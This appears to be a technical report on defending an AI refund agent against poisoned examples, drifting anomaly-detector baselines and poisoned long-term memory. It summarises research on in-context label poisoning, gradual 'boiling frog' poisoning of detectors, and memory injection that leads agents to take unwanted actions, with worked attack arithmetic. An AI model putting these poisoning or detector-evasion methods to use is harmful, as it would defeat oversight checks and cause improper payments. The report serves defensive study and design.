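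False examples can also mislead conventionally trained models. When Alparslan put false copies into the training data of such models, a random forest changed its answer almost every time, and CatBoost did so as often as the tabular foundation models. Only logistic regression, which fits a single simple boundary to all the data, hardly changed. In the intrusion tests, XGBoost, another conventional model, let through none of the marked attacks, but it had trained on clean data without the marked rows. Switching from in-context examples to a trained classifier would therefore not remove the need to check labels.

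### From network traffic to payments

Network traffic is only a stand-in for payments, and classifying it is easier than recognising fraud. Both models classified almost all of the traffic correctly before anyone tampered with the context. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, the best conventional model's F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 across four fraud datasets.

Fraud is also rare, often less than 1% of transactions, whereas half of the context rows in the intrusion tests were malicious. At a rate of 1%, a context of 2,000 rows would hold 20 fraudulent ones, and relabelling 5% of those 20 would change one row. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026), a study of credit risk, points out that the usual benchmarks for these models don't test how to build a context when one class is this rare.

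The labels also differ in meaning. An attack label records a fact about the traffic, while a label for whether the shop may pay $250 depends on a rule and an approval. A tabular model can only infer such a rule from rows, but a refund agent can read it, which might make the agent harder to mislead. Tabular models are also changing quickly, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) already lists a successor to TabPFN-2.5.

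### Language models as fraud and log detectors

Several researchers have tested how well language models detect fraud or faults from a few labelled examples. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* gave six open-weight models the 20 past transactions most similar to each new one, each with its verified label. The models were close to useless without these examples, which raised Gemma 3 12B's F1 from 0.01 to 0.59 on a dataset of real transactions. The best conventional model scored 0.82 there, and a conventional model came first on all four datasets.

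Gemma 3 relied heavily on the share of frauds among the retrieved cases, while two reasoning models also compared the details of each case with the new one. The test set from a simulated dataset of mobile payments contained 13 frauds. For 11 of them, every retrieved case was a fraud, and for the other two, none was. All six models caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%). Their answers apparently depended on which cases the search returned, so whoever controls the stored cases could control the answers.

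In *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection*, Pirmorad (2025) gave GPT-4o eight suspicious examples and four ordinary ones, each with an explanation. GPT-4o then classified 2,000 synthetic transactions, half of them laundering, and got 63.7% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported figures imply that it flagged about 40% of the ordinary transactions, so if only 1% of transactions were laundering, about one flag in 60 would be right. The two-to-one mix of examples may have led GPT-4o to flag so many transactions, but Pirmorad did not try other mixes.

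In *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection*, Patel (2026) found that five labelled examples raised GPT-4's F1 by about 0.03 to 0.04 on four datasets of computer logs, but it still scored below smaller models trained for the task. Patel also found that language models had trouble with unusual numbers that only a domain-specific threshold would reveal, which is a problem for an agent that must notice that $200 is unusual. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of spam text messages, examples improved some models and made others worse. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, and current models would probably score higher on all of these tasks.

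None of these studies corrupted the examples. No published test, at least among research preprints, appears to have given a language model false examples of fraud, money laundering or log anomalies and measured what it then let through. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* advises companies to test for poisoned retrieval but does not do so. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) altered the examples that language models read, but for general tasks. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) labelled malicious security alerts from a user called Alice as benign, but in a model's training data rather than its context. The closest test is by Yao and colleagues, who relabelled past refund decisions.

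A test by Wu and colleagues suggests that language models might share the weakness that Alparslan found. They hid an exact copy of the new item, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Three of the four models were almost always right, probably because they used the copy's label. If so, a copy with a false label could mislead them just as easily. Wu and colleagues didn't try that, and a model that can classify an item unaided might ignore a label that is plainly wrong.

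### A set of examples for the refund agent

The shop should start with closed cases that still have a full record and are old enough that a late audit or payment dispute is unlikely to change the outcome. The label should be the correct decision under the current rule, even if the shop decided differently. Decisions 7, 13, 16 and 19 could all go into the set if they are relabelled as requests to hold, because leaving them as "Paid" would teach the agent the clerks' mistakes.

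Somebody in finance who did not make the original decision should confirm each label from the rule and the record, without seeing the outcome. A second person should do the same, and any case they disagree on should stay out of the examples. Neither "Paid" in the log nor the agent's earlier verdict counts as confirmation. The reviewers should also write the customer's reason in their own words, so that no customer's text reaches the agent through an example. This would remove some possible markers, but not an odd amount or product code, so the reviewers should also look for any detail that appears only in cases with one label.

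Near-miss pairs are two cases that differ in one deciding fact and therefore need different decisions. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, use the same idea to check a model that reviews money-laundering alerts. They make small, plausible changes to a case and see whether the recommendation and its reasons change accordingly. Pairs like these would apply the idea to the refund agent's examples:

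| Pair | Request | Approval in the record | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $198, arrived broken | None | Pay |
| A | $202, arrived broken | None | Hold |
| B | $245, charged twice | For this order | Pay |
| B | $245, charged twice | For a different order | Hold |
| C | $260, arrived broken | For this order | Pay |
| C | $260, arrived broken | None | Hold |
| D | $230, never arrived, customer mentions an approval | For this order | Pay |
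| D | $230, never arrived, customer mentions an approval | None | Hold |

In each of pairs B, C and D, the two cases have the same amount and reason, so an agent that judges by those alone will get one case wrong. Pair A shows where the limit is. Real pairs this closely matched are rare, so reviewers can take a real case and write its partner by changing one fact, as long as they record which case they made up.

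Eight more cases from ordinary business, four to pay and four to hold, would bring the set to sixteen. The shop should order the list so that neither decision appears in long runs. If the shop has the agent fetch similar past cases for each request, which may well improve accuracy, the agent should draw only from the checked pool and always include both decisions. Otherwise, for a request about a broken lamp, it could fetch only lamp cases that ended in payment.

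Alparslan asks for three protections for the source of the examples, and all three suit the shop. Only the reviewers should be able to add or edit a case. The shop should record which examples the agent used for each decision, so it can trace an improper payment back to them. It should also recheck the examples when the agent uses them, for instance by checking that each label still agrees with the record and the current rule.

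Before using the set, the shop can test several orderings of the examples on about 250 other requests with confirmed answers, half of which the agent should hold. It should count improper payments and needless holds separately. An equal mix of examples may make the agent hold too many ordinary refunds, since most real requests are small and permitted. The trial should also include a version with no examples. If the agent follows the written $200 rule just as well without them, the shop can leave them out and have fewer labels to protect.

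## Choosing how fast the baseline updates

A checked set of examples stays the same until a reviewer edits it, but a baseline of usual activity has to change as the business does. If the shop's baseline updates slowly, honest January returns may look like fraud for weeks, but if it updates quickly, a run of dishonest claims can change what counts as usual within days. Security researchers analyzed this trade-off mathematically for a simple anomaly detector long before companies let language models issue refunds.

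### A detector that compares each case with an average

A centroid detector stores the mean of n past cases, called the centre, and a fixed distance, called the radius. If a new case is farther from the centre than the radius, the detector flags it. Otherwise it accepts the case and recalculates the mean to include it. A case can be a single number, such as an amount, or a list of numbers describing the product, the hour and the customer's history.

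Suppose the shop runs such a detector on refunds for phone accessories. The last 100 refunds average $40 and the radius is also $40, so the detector accepts anything up to $80 and would flag a claim for $160. No manager has to approve that claim because it is below the $200 limit, so the detector may be the only check that could stop it.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied an attacker who, much like a dishonest customer, can submit new cases but cannot edit or delete the stored ones. They assume the attacker knows how the detector works and what data it holds, because a defence should not depend on secrecy. Flagged cases never enter the mean, so the attacker can move it only with cases that the detector accepts. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that they keep the radius fixed because a radius that adjusted itself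 would need complicated rules, and an attacker could poison it too.

An accepted case lies at most one radius from the centre, which limits how far it can move the mean. Kloft and Laskov prove that the most effective cases lie exactly one radius away, in the direction of the claim the attacker eventually wants to make, so the worst case is easy to calculate.

### A fixed window or an unlimited memory

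Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, and suppose for now that every new case comes from the attacker.

A detector with a fixed window always holds n cases, so each new case replaces an old one. If the new case lies one radius from the centre and replaces an average case, the centre moves by 1/n of a radius. Moving the centre by D radii therefore takes nD such cases.

With unlimited memory, the detector keeps every case, and each new one is a smaller part of a growing total. The first moves the centre by 1/(n+1) of a radius, the next by 1/(n+2), and so on:

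D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for i shows that a shift of D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) cases, where e is about 2.718.

The detector will accept a $160 refund only once its centre reaches $120, which is $80 (two radii) above the starting point. With n = 100, moving the centre that far takes 200 refunds if the detector has a fixed window and about 640 if it has unlimited memory.

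| Shift of the centre | Largest refund accepted | Refunds needed, fixed window | Refunds needed, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | $100 | 50 | 65 |
| 1 radius | $120 | 100 | 172 |
| 2 radii | $160 | 200 | 639 |
| 3 radii | $200 | 300 | 1,909 |
| 4 radii | $240 | 400 | 5,360 |

Unlimited memory is a strong defence against large shifts but hardly hinders small ones.

The figures for the fixed window are exact if the detector removes an average case each time, and right on average if it removes a random one. The shop's log of recent decisions drops the oldest case, as most windows do. This is somewhat worse for the defender, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent. The oldest cases are the honest ones, so each of the first 100 dishonest refunds pushes out a refund of about $40 while the mean is already rising. With the shop's numbers, about 117 dishonest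 refunds, rather than 200, would be enough to make $160 look normal.

A detector could also remove the stored case that most resembles the new one, to keep its cases varied. In simulations by Kloft and Laskov, the attacker's progress was still linear, and was faster when each case had more features. They also tried this rule on real web traffic, with a window of 250 requests and 20 kinds of malicious request. The attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the window to get a malicious request accepted.

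A long memory also slows the detector's adjustment to honest change. Suppose the shop has 10,000 stored refunds averaging $40, then starts selling more expensive accessories, and honest refunds now average $60. After 1,000 of the new refunds, a detector with unlimited memory has a centre of only $41.82, even if it accepted every one of them, so it still flags anything above about $82. A detector with a window of 100 would have adjusted fully after the first 100 new refunds.

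Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. If the window is ten times as long, an attacker has to submit ten times as many cases, but the baseline also takes ten times as long to catch up with a legitimate change.

### Limiting the attacker's share

So far we have assumed that the attacker controls every new case, which is unlikely in a working shop. Let ν (nu) be the share of new cases that come from the attacker. The rest are honest and, on average, fall at the original centre.

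Each attacker's case moves the centre outwards by 1/n of a radius. Each honest case pulls it back by D/n on average, so the pull gets stronger as the centre moves further away. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives a ceiling:

D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 10% of the cases can shift the centre by 0.11 radii on average. For the accessories, that is $4.44, which raises the largest accepted refund from $80 to about $84. A $160 claim stays far above that limit, however long the attack lasts. A shift of D radii requires a share of D/(1 + D), so the two-radius shift needed to get $160 accepted would take two-thirds of all cases.

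This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's theorem, which gives the expected shift after i cases as (1 − c)ν/(1 − ν), where c = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i. As i grows, c shrinks towards zero and the shift approaches the ceiling. With a 10% share and a window of 100, the centre has moved halfway to the ceiling after about 77 cases and 95% of the way after about 330.

The window length n affects only c, so a longer window delays the shift without changing the ceiling. Once the attacker's share is limited, a long window matters mainly because it reduces random variation. The ceiling applies to the average shift, so a particular run can exceed it by chance. With a window of 100, the theorem bounds the long-run standard deviation at about 0.08 radii, or $3.

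The theorem assumes that the detector always accepts honest cases, however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and later drop it. If the accessories' centre moved to $50, the detector would accept only refunds between $10 and $90. It would reject an honest refund of $5, which would have pulled the centre back more than most. As the detector rejects more honest cases, the attacker's cases make up a larger share of those it accepts.

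They therefore add a limit, α, on the share of honest cases that the detector may reject. If false positives exceed α, the system reloads a safe copy of the baseline and stops updating. The ceiling on the expected shift becomes:

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When α is zero, this is the earlier formula. If the attacker's share is 10%, the ceiling rises from 0.11 radii when α is zero to only 0.12 when α is 0.5%, but to 0.17 when α is 5%.

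Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for instance for 24 hours, to measure false positives before the data affect the centre. This works for a busy website, but the shop gets only about 40 requests on an ordinary day. A single false alarm would be 2.5% of a day's requests, so the shop would need at least a month of data to notice a rate of 0.5%.

In tests on web traffic, an attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of all requests, depending on the kind of malicious request. For one kind, the formula predicted 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. These shares are small because the malicious requests initially lay less than 0.2 radii outside the boundary, whereas the $160 claim lies two radii outside it.

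Kloft and Laskov argue that an attacker could find it impractical to control even such shares of a busy site's traffic. It would be much easier in a small shop, where four or five requests a day make up 10% of the total. The theorem also assumes that each case is equally likely to come from the attacker, whatever came before it, but real attackers can send their requests together. Someone who makes 120 of a month's 1,200 requests has a 10% share, but if all 120 arrive one after another, they fill the whole window and can shift the centre by at least 1.2 radii. The shop would therefore have to limit the share over every run of requests as long as the window, not just over each month.

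### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley and Intel had already shown how gradual poisoning could work against a more elaborate detector. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), they studied a monitor for Abilene, an academic network with 12 main sites. The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in the data, and flagged any traffic that didn't fit those patterns. To flood one route through the network without setting off an alarm, the simulated attacker first added irregular junk traffic to that route.

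On clean data, the monitor missed 4% of floods. When junk sent within one week raised average traffic on the poisoned links by 4%, the monitor missed about twice as many, and with a 10% rise it missed 24%. In a slower version, which the researchers called "boiling frog" poisoning, the volume rose by 5% each week. After three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of going undetected. Using more patterns to describe normal traffic did not protect the monitor.

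*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) explains why the slow version works. The monitor retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever it had flagged. Junk traffic in amounts too small to flag stayed in the training data, so the retrained monitor tolerated a little more. The shop's accessories detector would fail the same way if each slightly high refund it accepted raised the limit for the next one.

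The researchers tested the gradual scheme on simulated traffic whose weekly pattern stayed constant. They had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much that the monitor did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. The 50% figure is therefore evidence about networks with steady traffic. In a business whose traffic swings widely by season, the baseline might be unreliable before anyone tries to poison it.

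### A baseline that resists outliers

The same paper presents a defence, also called ANTIDOTE, which replaces statistics that a few extreme values can distort. It centres the data on a form of median instead of the mean. It uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median multiplied by a constant, instead of the variance. It sets the alarm threshold from the same kind of statistics, using a distribution in which extreme values are more likely than in a normal distribution.

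Rubinstein and colleagues report that with moderate amounts of junk, the original monitor did little better than random guessing, whereas poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE. ANTIDOTE also kept more of the contaminated data out of training and protected nearly every route. Without poisoning, it was about as accurate as the original.

For refunds, the simplest version of this idea is to replace the mean with the median. If 90 accessories refunds are for $40 and an attacker adds ten for $80, the mean rises to $44 but the median stays at $40. The median stops helping once most refunds are dishonest, because the middle refund is then dishonest too. It is also slow to reflect honest changes. If more expensive accessories account for a third of refunds, the median will mostly ignore them, and it will follow them closely only as they approach half. A robust baseline therefore still updates slowly,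 at least for changes that begin with a minority of customers.

### Do neural networks resist better?

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found stronger resistance in autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. The study used recordings from a small working water-treatment plant. The attacker falsified sensor readings, for instance by reporting a low water level so that a tank would overflow. The detector retrained only on new readings that had not set off an alarm.

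The researchers wrote two algorithms to search for readings that would gradually lead the detector to accept an attack. Neither algorithm could hide any of the ten attacks at full size. When the researchers scaled the attacks down, they could get four past the detector, but adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the plant's physics helped. Water levels, flows and valve positions depend on one another, so a false level tends to conflict with the other readings.

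Two years later, a paper with the same lead author largely reversed this result. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tried seven attacks on the same plant. They could hide all seven from a detector that examined two consecutive readings at a time, and six when it examined 10, 20 or 30. They also hid all four attacks they tried on a simulated chemical plant, although in one case the detector raised an alarm just before the plant shut down.

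With unlimited time, the algorithms could make the detector accept almost any target on artificial signals. The researchers consider such long attacks impractical, because normal changes in the plant would gradually undo the effect and a human operator might notice. Since 2020 they had also changed their method to simulate attacks by altering recordings of normal operation, so it is hard to say how much of the reversal came from better algorithms. The later paper is the safer guide for a builder, because a defence that failed in one reasonable set-up could fail in another.

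Three defences helped. A lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on the water-plant data the threshold could fall to a quarter of its usual value without causing false positives. Using longer sequences of readings also helped, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The third defence was to run two detectors that examined sequences of different lengths and raise an alarm if either one detected an anomaly. In a test on artificial signals, hiding an attack took 8 poisoned samples against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence one and 62 against both together.

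Some facts about refunds are connected, though not by physical laws. A refund should not exceed the price paid, and a claim that a parcel never arrived should match the courier's tracking data. By analogy with the extra sensors, a detector that compares several such facts should be harder to shift than one that uses only refund amounts, provided the customer does not control all of those facts. The 2022 results suggest this would slow an attacker but not necessarily stop one.

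### Recent work on slow drift

There is little research on this problem so far. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied corruption of such detectors' training data much less than evasion, in which an attacker disguises a case without changing the detector.

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how slow a change has to be to go unnoticed when no attacker is involved. Simulated robots walked for 1,000 steps, and from step 300 a steadily growing error distorted their velocity readings. A model predicted each next reading, and an alarm sounded when the predictions became much worse than they had been before the drift. The alarm almost never sounded below a certain rate of drift and almost always sounded slightly above it. This critical rate varied about tenfold with the settings of a single detector,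 but a more accurate prediction model did not lower it. One fragile robot usually fell over before any alarm sounded.

Hong's detectors compared each run with a fixed baseline from before the drift, so the baseline could not have adapted to it. They still missed the slow drift because it stayed within ordinary variation until the run ended. Freezing the shop's baseline would therefore not expose every gradual change. If refunds normally vary by $20, a $2 rise in the average refund could go undetected for a long time.

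None of the detectors detected an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle, which Hong attributes to the ups and downs cancelling out. The error's size may also have contributed, because it never exceeded 0.5, while a steady drift of 0.003 per step reaches 2.1 by the end of a run.

A detector can also add up small deviations over time, so many slight changes in the same direction eventually set off an alarm. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tried such a test on data that an agent would use to update its model of its environment. The test caught aggressive poisoning but was less effective when the attacker kept the poisoned data close to clean data. Other tests of this kind might do better.

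### What carries over to a language model

A language model's context is like a fixed window in that old material drops out as new material arrives. At 40 requests a day, the log of the last twenty decisions covers half a day. Someone who obtains four improper refunds in the morning supplies a fifth of the history the agent reads that afternoon.

Even without a deliberate burst, the share of improper decisions in a short log varies a lot by chance. If 10% of decisions are improper, a log of twenty contains two on average, but about 13% of such logs contain four or more, which is at least 20% of the log. A log of 200 would almost never reach that share.

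The shop can avoid much of this problem without making the log longer, because it can choose the number of rows the agent reads separately from the period they come from. If it drew twenty rows at random from the past three months, or about 3,600 decisions, a row from a burst of twenty improper refunds would appear in only about one log in nine. The agent would see less of what happened this week, but the shop could supply recent volumes as a separate figure.

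The formulas for centroid detectors do not apply to language models. A centroid detector's radius limits how far one accepted case can move the mean, but a language model has no fixed distance or threshold that limits the influence of a single row. Alparslan's tests on tabular models and Liu's on language models both included cases in which one row reversed the answer. A builder therefore cannot use the formulas to calculate how far forty bad precedents will move an agent.

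The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) does not apply either, because it depends on honest cases pulling the centre back more strongly the further it moves from them. Honest rows may have no such effect on a language model, and it is unclear whether even refusals cancel out improper payments. On the other hand, an agent also has its training and its written rule, which remain when old rows drop out. A centroid detector with a fixed window has no equivalent and can eventually lose all of its original cases.

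A short log limits the number of bad precedents, an advantage the centroid analysis leaves out. A log of twenty rows can't contain 36 improper payments. A short log is safer if the agent responds to the number of bad precedents, as the formula from Bigelow and colleagues suggests, but a longer one is safer if the agent responds to their share of the log. The shop can find out which it responds to by adding harmless rows to its test log.

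### Using a fast and a slow baseline together

The shop can use ordinary software to calculate a baseline with an explicit distance and threshold, then give the agent only the result, instead of relying on the agent's sense of what is usual. The centroid formulas would apply to that software, as far as their assumptions hold.

The accessories could have two baselines, a fast one with a window of 100 refunds and a slow one with a window of 2,000. Both start with a centre of $40 and a radius of $40. If a person reviews any claim that either baseline flags, and only refunds that pass both can update them, an attacker has to shift both before a $160 claim is accepted automatically. By the linear formula, that would take about 4,000 refunds, or 100 days at the usual volume of requests, even if every request came from the attacker.

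The fast baseline would still be useful to the reviewer if it could also learn from flagged claims that a person has confirmed as honest. A $90 claim that fits this week's refunds but not those of the past few months would mean something changed recently. The change might be a new product or the start of a fraud, and the shop could compare the claim with fixed reference cases to help tell which. The drawback is that the slow baseline would flag many honest January returns, which adds work at busy times. Comparing January with the previous January would probably remove some of these false alarms.

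The shop should also save a dated copy of each baseline so it can return to an earlier one after discovering a fraud. This is easy when the baseline is a mean, which is a single number. It is much harder when the agent has a long-term memory, because a bad precedent may survive in a note the agent wrote about it even after it has dropped out of the log.

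## Deciding what enters long-term memory

An agent's long-term memory is text it stores in one session and can read in a later one. A bad refund drops out of the shop's log of twenty decisions within half a day, but an agent that saved the refund to long-term memory could retrieve it months later, whenever a similar request comes in.

### How a stored case comes back

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes a common design for an agent's long-term memory. When the agent finishes a task and judges it successful, it stores the request and the steps it took. When a new request arrives, it searches the store for similar ones and copies the best matches into its context as demonstrations. It tends to handle the new request the way it handled those, and if that seems to work, it stores the result as another example.

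Success is a weak test for refunds, because the payment goes through, the customer stops writing and the task looks finished whether or not a manager approved the refund.

The search often compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, write the score of a stored record as:

score = w × similarity between the new request and the stored one

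Here w is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the record should count. Conventional systems set w to 1 for every record, so a verified decision and a clerk's mistake get the same weight. Similarity measures only whether two requests are about the same thing, not who wrote the record or whether the decision was right.

Suppose the shop replaces its log with a memory that returns the three most similar past decisions. For the $250 lamp that arrived broken, these would probably be decisions 7, 13 and 19, which were all large refunds for broken items, made without a manager's approval. Only four of the twenty rows in the log were unapproved payments, but all three retrieved cases would be. If the agent then refunded the lamp without approval, it would add a fourth case like these to the memory.

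A bad example can get into this cycle in several ways. The agent may store its own mistake as a success, or save a customer's false claim as a fact. It may read a document that contains invented cases. Someone with access to the database may edit it. A summary may keep a decision but lose the condition that justified it. Even if every record is accurate, the search may return only the ones that support payment.

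### Retrieving a bad example and following it

Srivastava and He tested how often an agent retrieves planted records from its memory. They gave a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o a store of 110 records. Of these, 100 described sound practice, and 10 were planted records that labelled unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation step, as safe. Across 12 ordinary requests, the agent's search returned 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the store.

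The search often returned the planted records because their wording resembled common requests. Srivastava and He also wrote the 12 test requests themselves, so the planted records' share of the results might be quite different in a working system. They conclude that the agent then adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only which records the search returned, not what the agent did next.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured storage, retrieval and behaviour separately. Their agent worked through a series of tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with a fresh context for each task and a shared memory across them. The researchers added one unwanted instruction to a tool's output during the first task, then left the agent alone. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, before the researchers tried to make the instruction more effective:

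| Memory system | What it stores | Runs in which the instruction was stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Retrievals that led to the unwanted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 23% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 98% | 33% | 23% |
| Letta | Memory in several layers | 99% | 65% | 24% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 14% |
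| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 98% | 86% | 24% |

In four of the systems, the agent acted on about a quarter of retrievals, so *MemoryGraft*'s figure of 47.9% could correspond to a much smaller change in behaviour. That change can't be calculated from these results, because Yang and colleagues planted an instruction, while Srivastava and He planted examples. The proportion also depends on the instruction's wording. After another model refined the instruction for each memory system, the agent acted on 29% to 64% of retrievals.

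The instruction also spread, because an agent that followed it or merely read it sometimes wrote it into a new memory. Among later tasks in which the agent retrieved the original or a copy, 18% to 40% involved a copy, depending on the system. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies may make an instruction look like an established requirement.

A memory that already held about 48 ordinary conversations gave some protection, because the planted text had more competition. The agent then took the unwanted action in at most about 5% of later tasks. But with Memora, it still did so at least once in 45% of runs. Even one improper payment in a long series may matter to a shop.

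### Five points at which a memory can go wrong

Some agents condense individual cases into a general policy, such as "refund broken lamps promptly", and consult that instead of keeping the cases. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines how this condensing can go wrong. In its main tests, a model read a few past experiences, wrote a policy of at most 120 words, and then answered a new question using only that policy.

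They built 1,016 cases, each with a clean version and a poisoned version that differ at one point:

| Point of intervention | What differs in the poisoned version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The text of the stored policy | The later question |
| Evidence | Three of the four experiences are forged | One genuine experience and the total number |
| Scope | Six genuine experiences make a local practice look general | The number of experiences |
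| Selection | Memory keeps a different four of nine genuine experiences | The pool of nine |
| Order | Memory absorbs six genuine experiences in a different order | The six experiences |

In one scenario, an agent should merge two support tickets as duplicates only if the account and order numbers match. In the forged evidence, someone merges tickets that don't match, and the customer is satisfied. In a content case about failing software, the clean policy allows a restart only if no live customers are affected, while the poisoned policy recommends a restart without that condition. A policy that omits the $200 limit would have the same fault.

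A language model wrote the scenarios, and a fixed program turned them into paired cases. Two reviewers inspected all 1,016 and sent 48 back for regeneration. Nobody chose or changed a case based on whether the attack worked.

Pan and colleagues count a question as eligible only if the model answers it correctly both with no memory and with the clean memory. This excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so in every counted failure, the agent would have been right with no memory.

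These are the attack success rates on multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.0% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.7% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% |
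| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% |

Each model has its own set of eligible questions, so the table is not a strict ranking. The sets in the table overlap heavily because about 96% of the multiple-choice questions were eligible on average. When the models answered in their own words, only about two-thirds of the questions were eligible. Average success rates on those ran from 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 87.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Confirmed successes made up between 33.5% and 60.7% of all the questions, eligible or not.

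The models could not look anything up. A refund agent that can check whether a manager approved an order could discover that its memory is wrong, so these rates may overstate the danger to it.

### How genuine successes produce a bad policy

Claude Sonnet 5 resisted forged evidence fairly well, giving the attacker's answer on 19.1% of eligible questions. It gave the attacker's answer on 52.4% when the memory contained only genuine experiences but kept the wrong four out of nine. So a shop could verify every stored case and still have an agent that pays when it should not.

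This happens because a successful outcome shows only that an action worked once. Someone may merge two unverified tickets and turn out to be right, but that does not make it wise to merge the next two. Likewise, a customer who received $230 without approval may have had a valid claim.

In the scope cases, the damage appeared only outside the conditions the experiences came from. With the poisoned memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 99.4% of questions correctly within those conditions and 26.7% outside them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 100% and 52.0%. A shop whose agent learned from refunds below $200 would miss the problem if it tested the agent only on more refunds below $200.

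In the selection cases, most of the missing experiences showed when not to act. When the models could read all nine experiences, DeepSeek's share of correct answers rose from 28.8% to 96.2% and Claude's from 47.6% to 93.7%. The full set gave them more evidence as well as better-balanced evidence, so balance may not explain the whole gain. Selecting genuine table rows did no systematic harm in the tests by Nassiri and colleagues, but those tests kept the numbers of benign and malicious rows equal. The selection here changed which policy the remaining experiences supported.

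The shop could make such a selection without an attacker. If the memory stores only completed tasks, it will store payments but may leave out requests the agent held, since a held request has no successful ending. A policy written from that memory would include little about when to hold a request.

The order cases need more caution. Each contained three experiences that favoured the correct action and three that favoured the wrong one, and the poisoned version ended with the wrong ones. The model updated its policy after each experience, and its instructions told it not to invent a condition that would reconcile conflicting outcomes. A sensible clerk would look for such a condition, and might notice that the approved refunds went through properly and the others did not. The test therefore shows how one updating procedure behaves, and an agent free to add conditions might do better.

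The attack success rate depended heavily on the procedure. On questions eligible under every procedure tested, the rate for DeepSeek was 53.7% with the standard updates, 99.3% when newer experiences counted for more, and zero when the model read all six experiences together before writing the policy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding rates were 33.5%, 58.0% and 1.7%. Reading everything together is easy with six experiences, but Pan and colleagues did not test it on long histories.

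An outsider may be able to affect which examples enter the memory, or their order, without having access to it. Pan and colleagues simulated a memory that keeps only the latest successes, and another that absorbs successes as they arrive. They reproduced the poisoned versions just by changing when genuine events finished. They assumed complete control over the timing, which a customer is unlikely to have, but if a shop's agent keeps the most recent refunds in memory, customers can still influence what that memory contains.

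The order of experiences stopped mattering when the memory stored each one separately and never merged them. In all 209 order cases, the search then returned the same records and the model gave the same answer. Forged records still succeeded 50.2% of the time. Separate storage also leaves part of the selection problem, because a similarity search still selects records each time. In the lamp example, it would select three unapproved payments.

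### Money, memory and real incidents

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, found a similar effect in ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that can trade and transfer cryptocurrency. ElizaOS keeps one history for all users and platforms, including past successful transfers. Warnings in the agent's instructions blocked an improper transfer request on the social network X. But when the agent's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, none of the warnings the researchers tried blocked the improper request. They think the earlier transfer made the new request look consistent with normal activity.

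This is close to the shop's problem with decision 11, where a proper approval could make an improper payment look routine. Patlan and colleagues describe the effect but don't give a rate for it. Their benchmark instead mostly measured whether false instructions or plans in the agent's memory changed what it did with money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the altered memories in 55.1% of tests, but it almost never followed similar text hidden in the data it was reading. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date. The contrast is still useful because a model that ignores instructions in outside text may follow the same text when it appears in its own memory.

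The researchers also showed, on a test network, that false text entered through Discord could redirect a transfer that a different user requested on X. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be one customer's conversation affecting another's refund, which can happen only if the agent uses the same memory for both customers.

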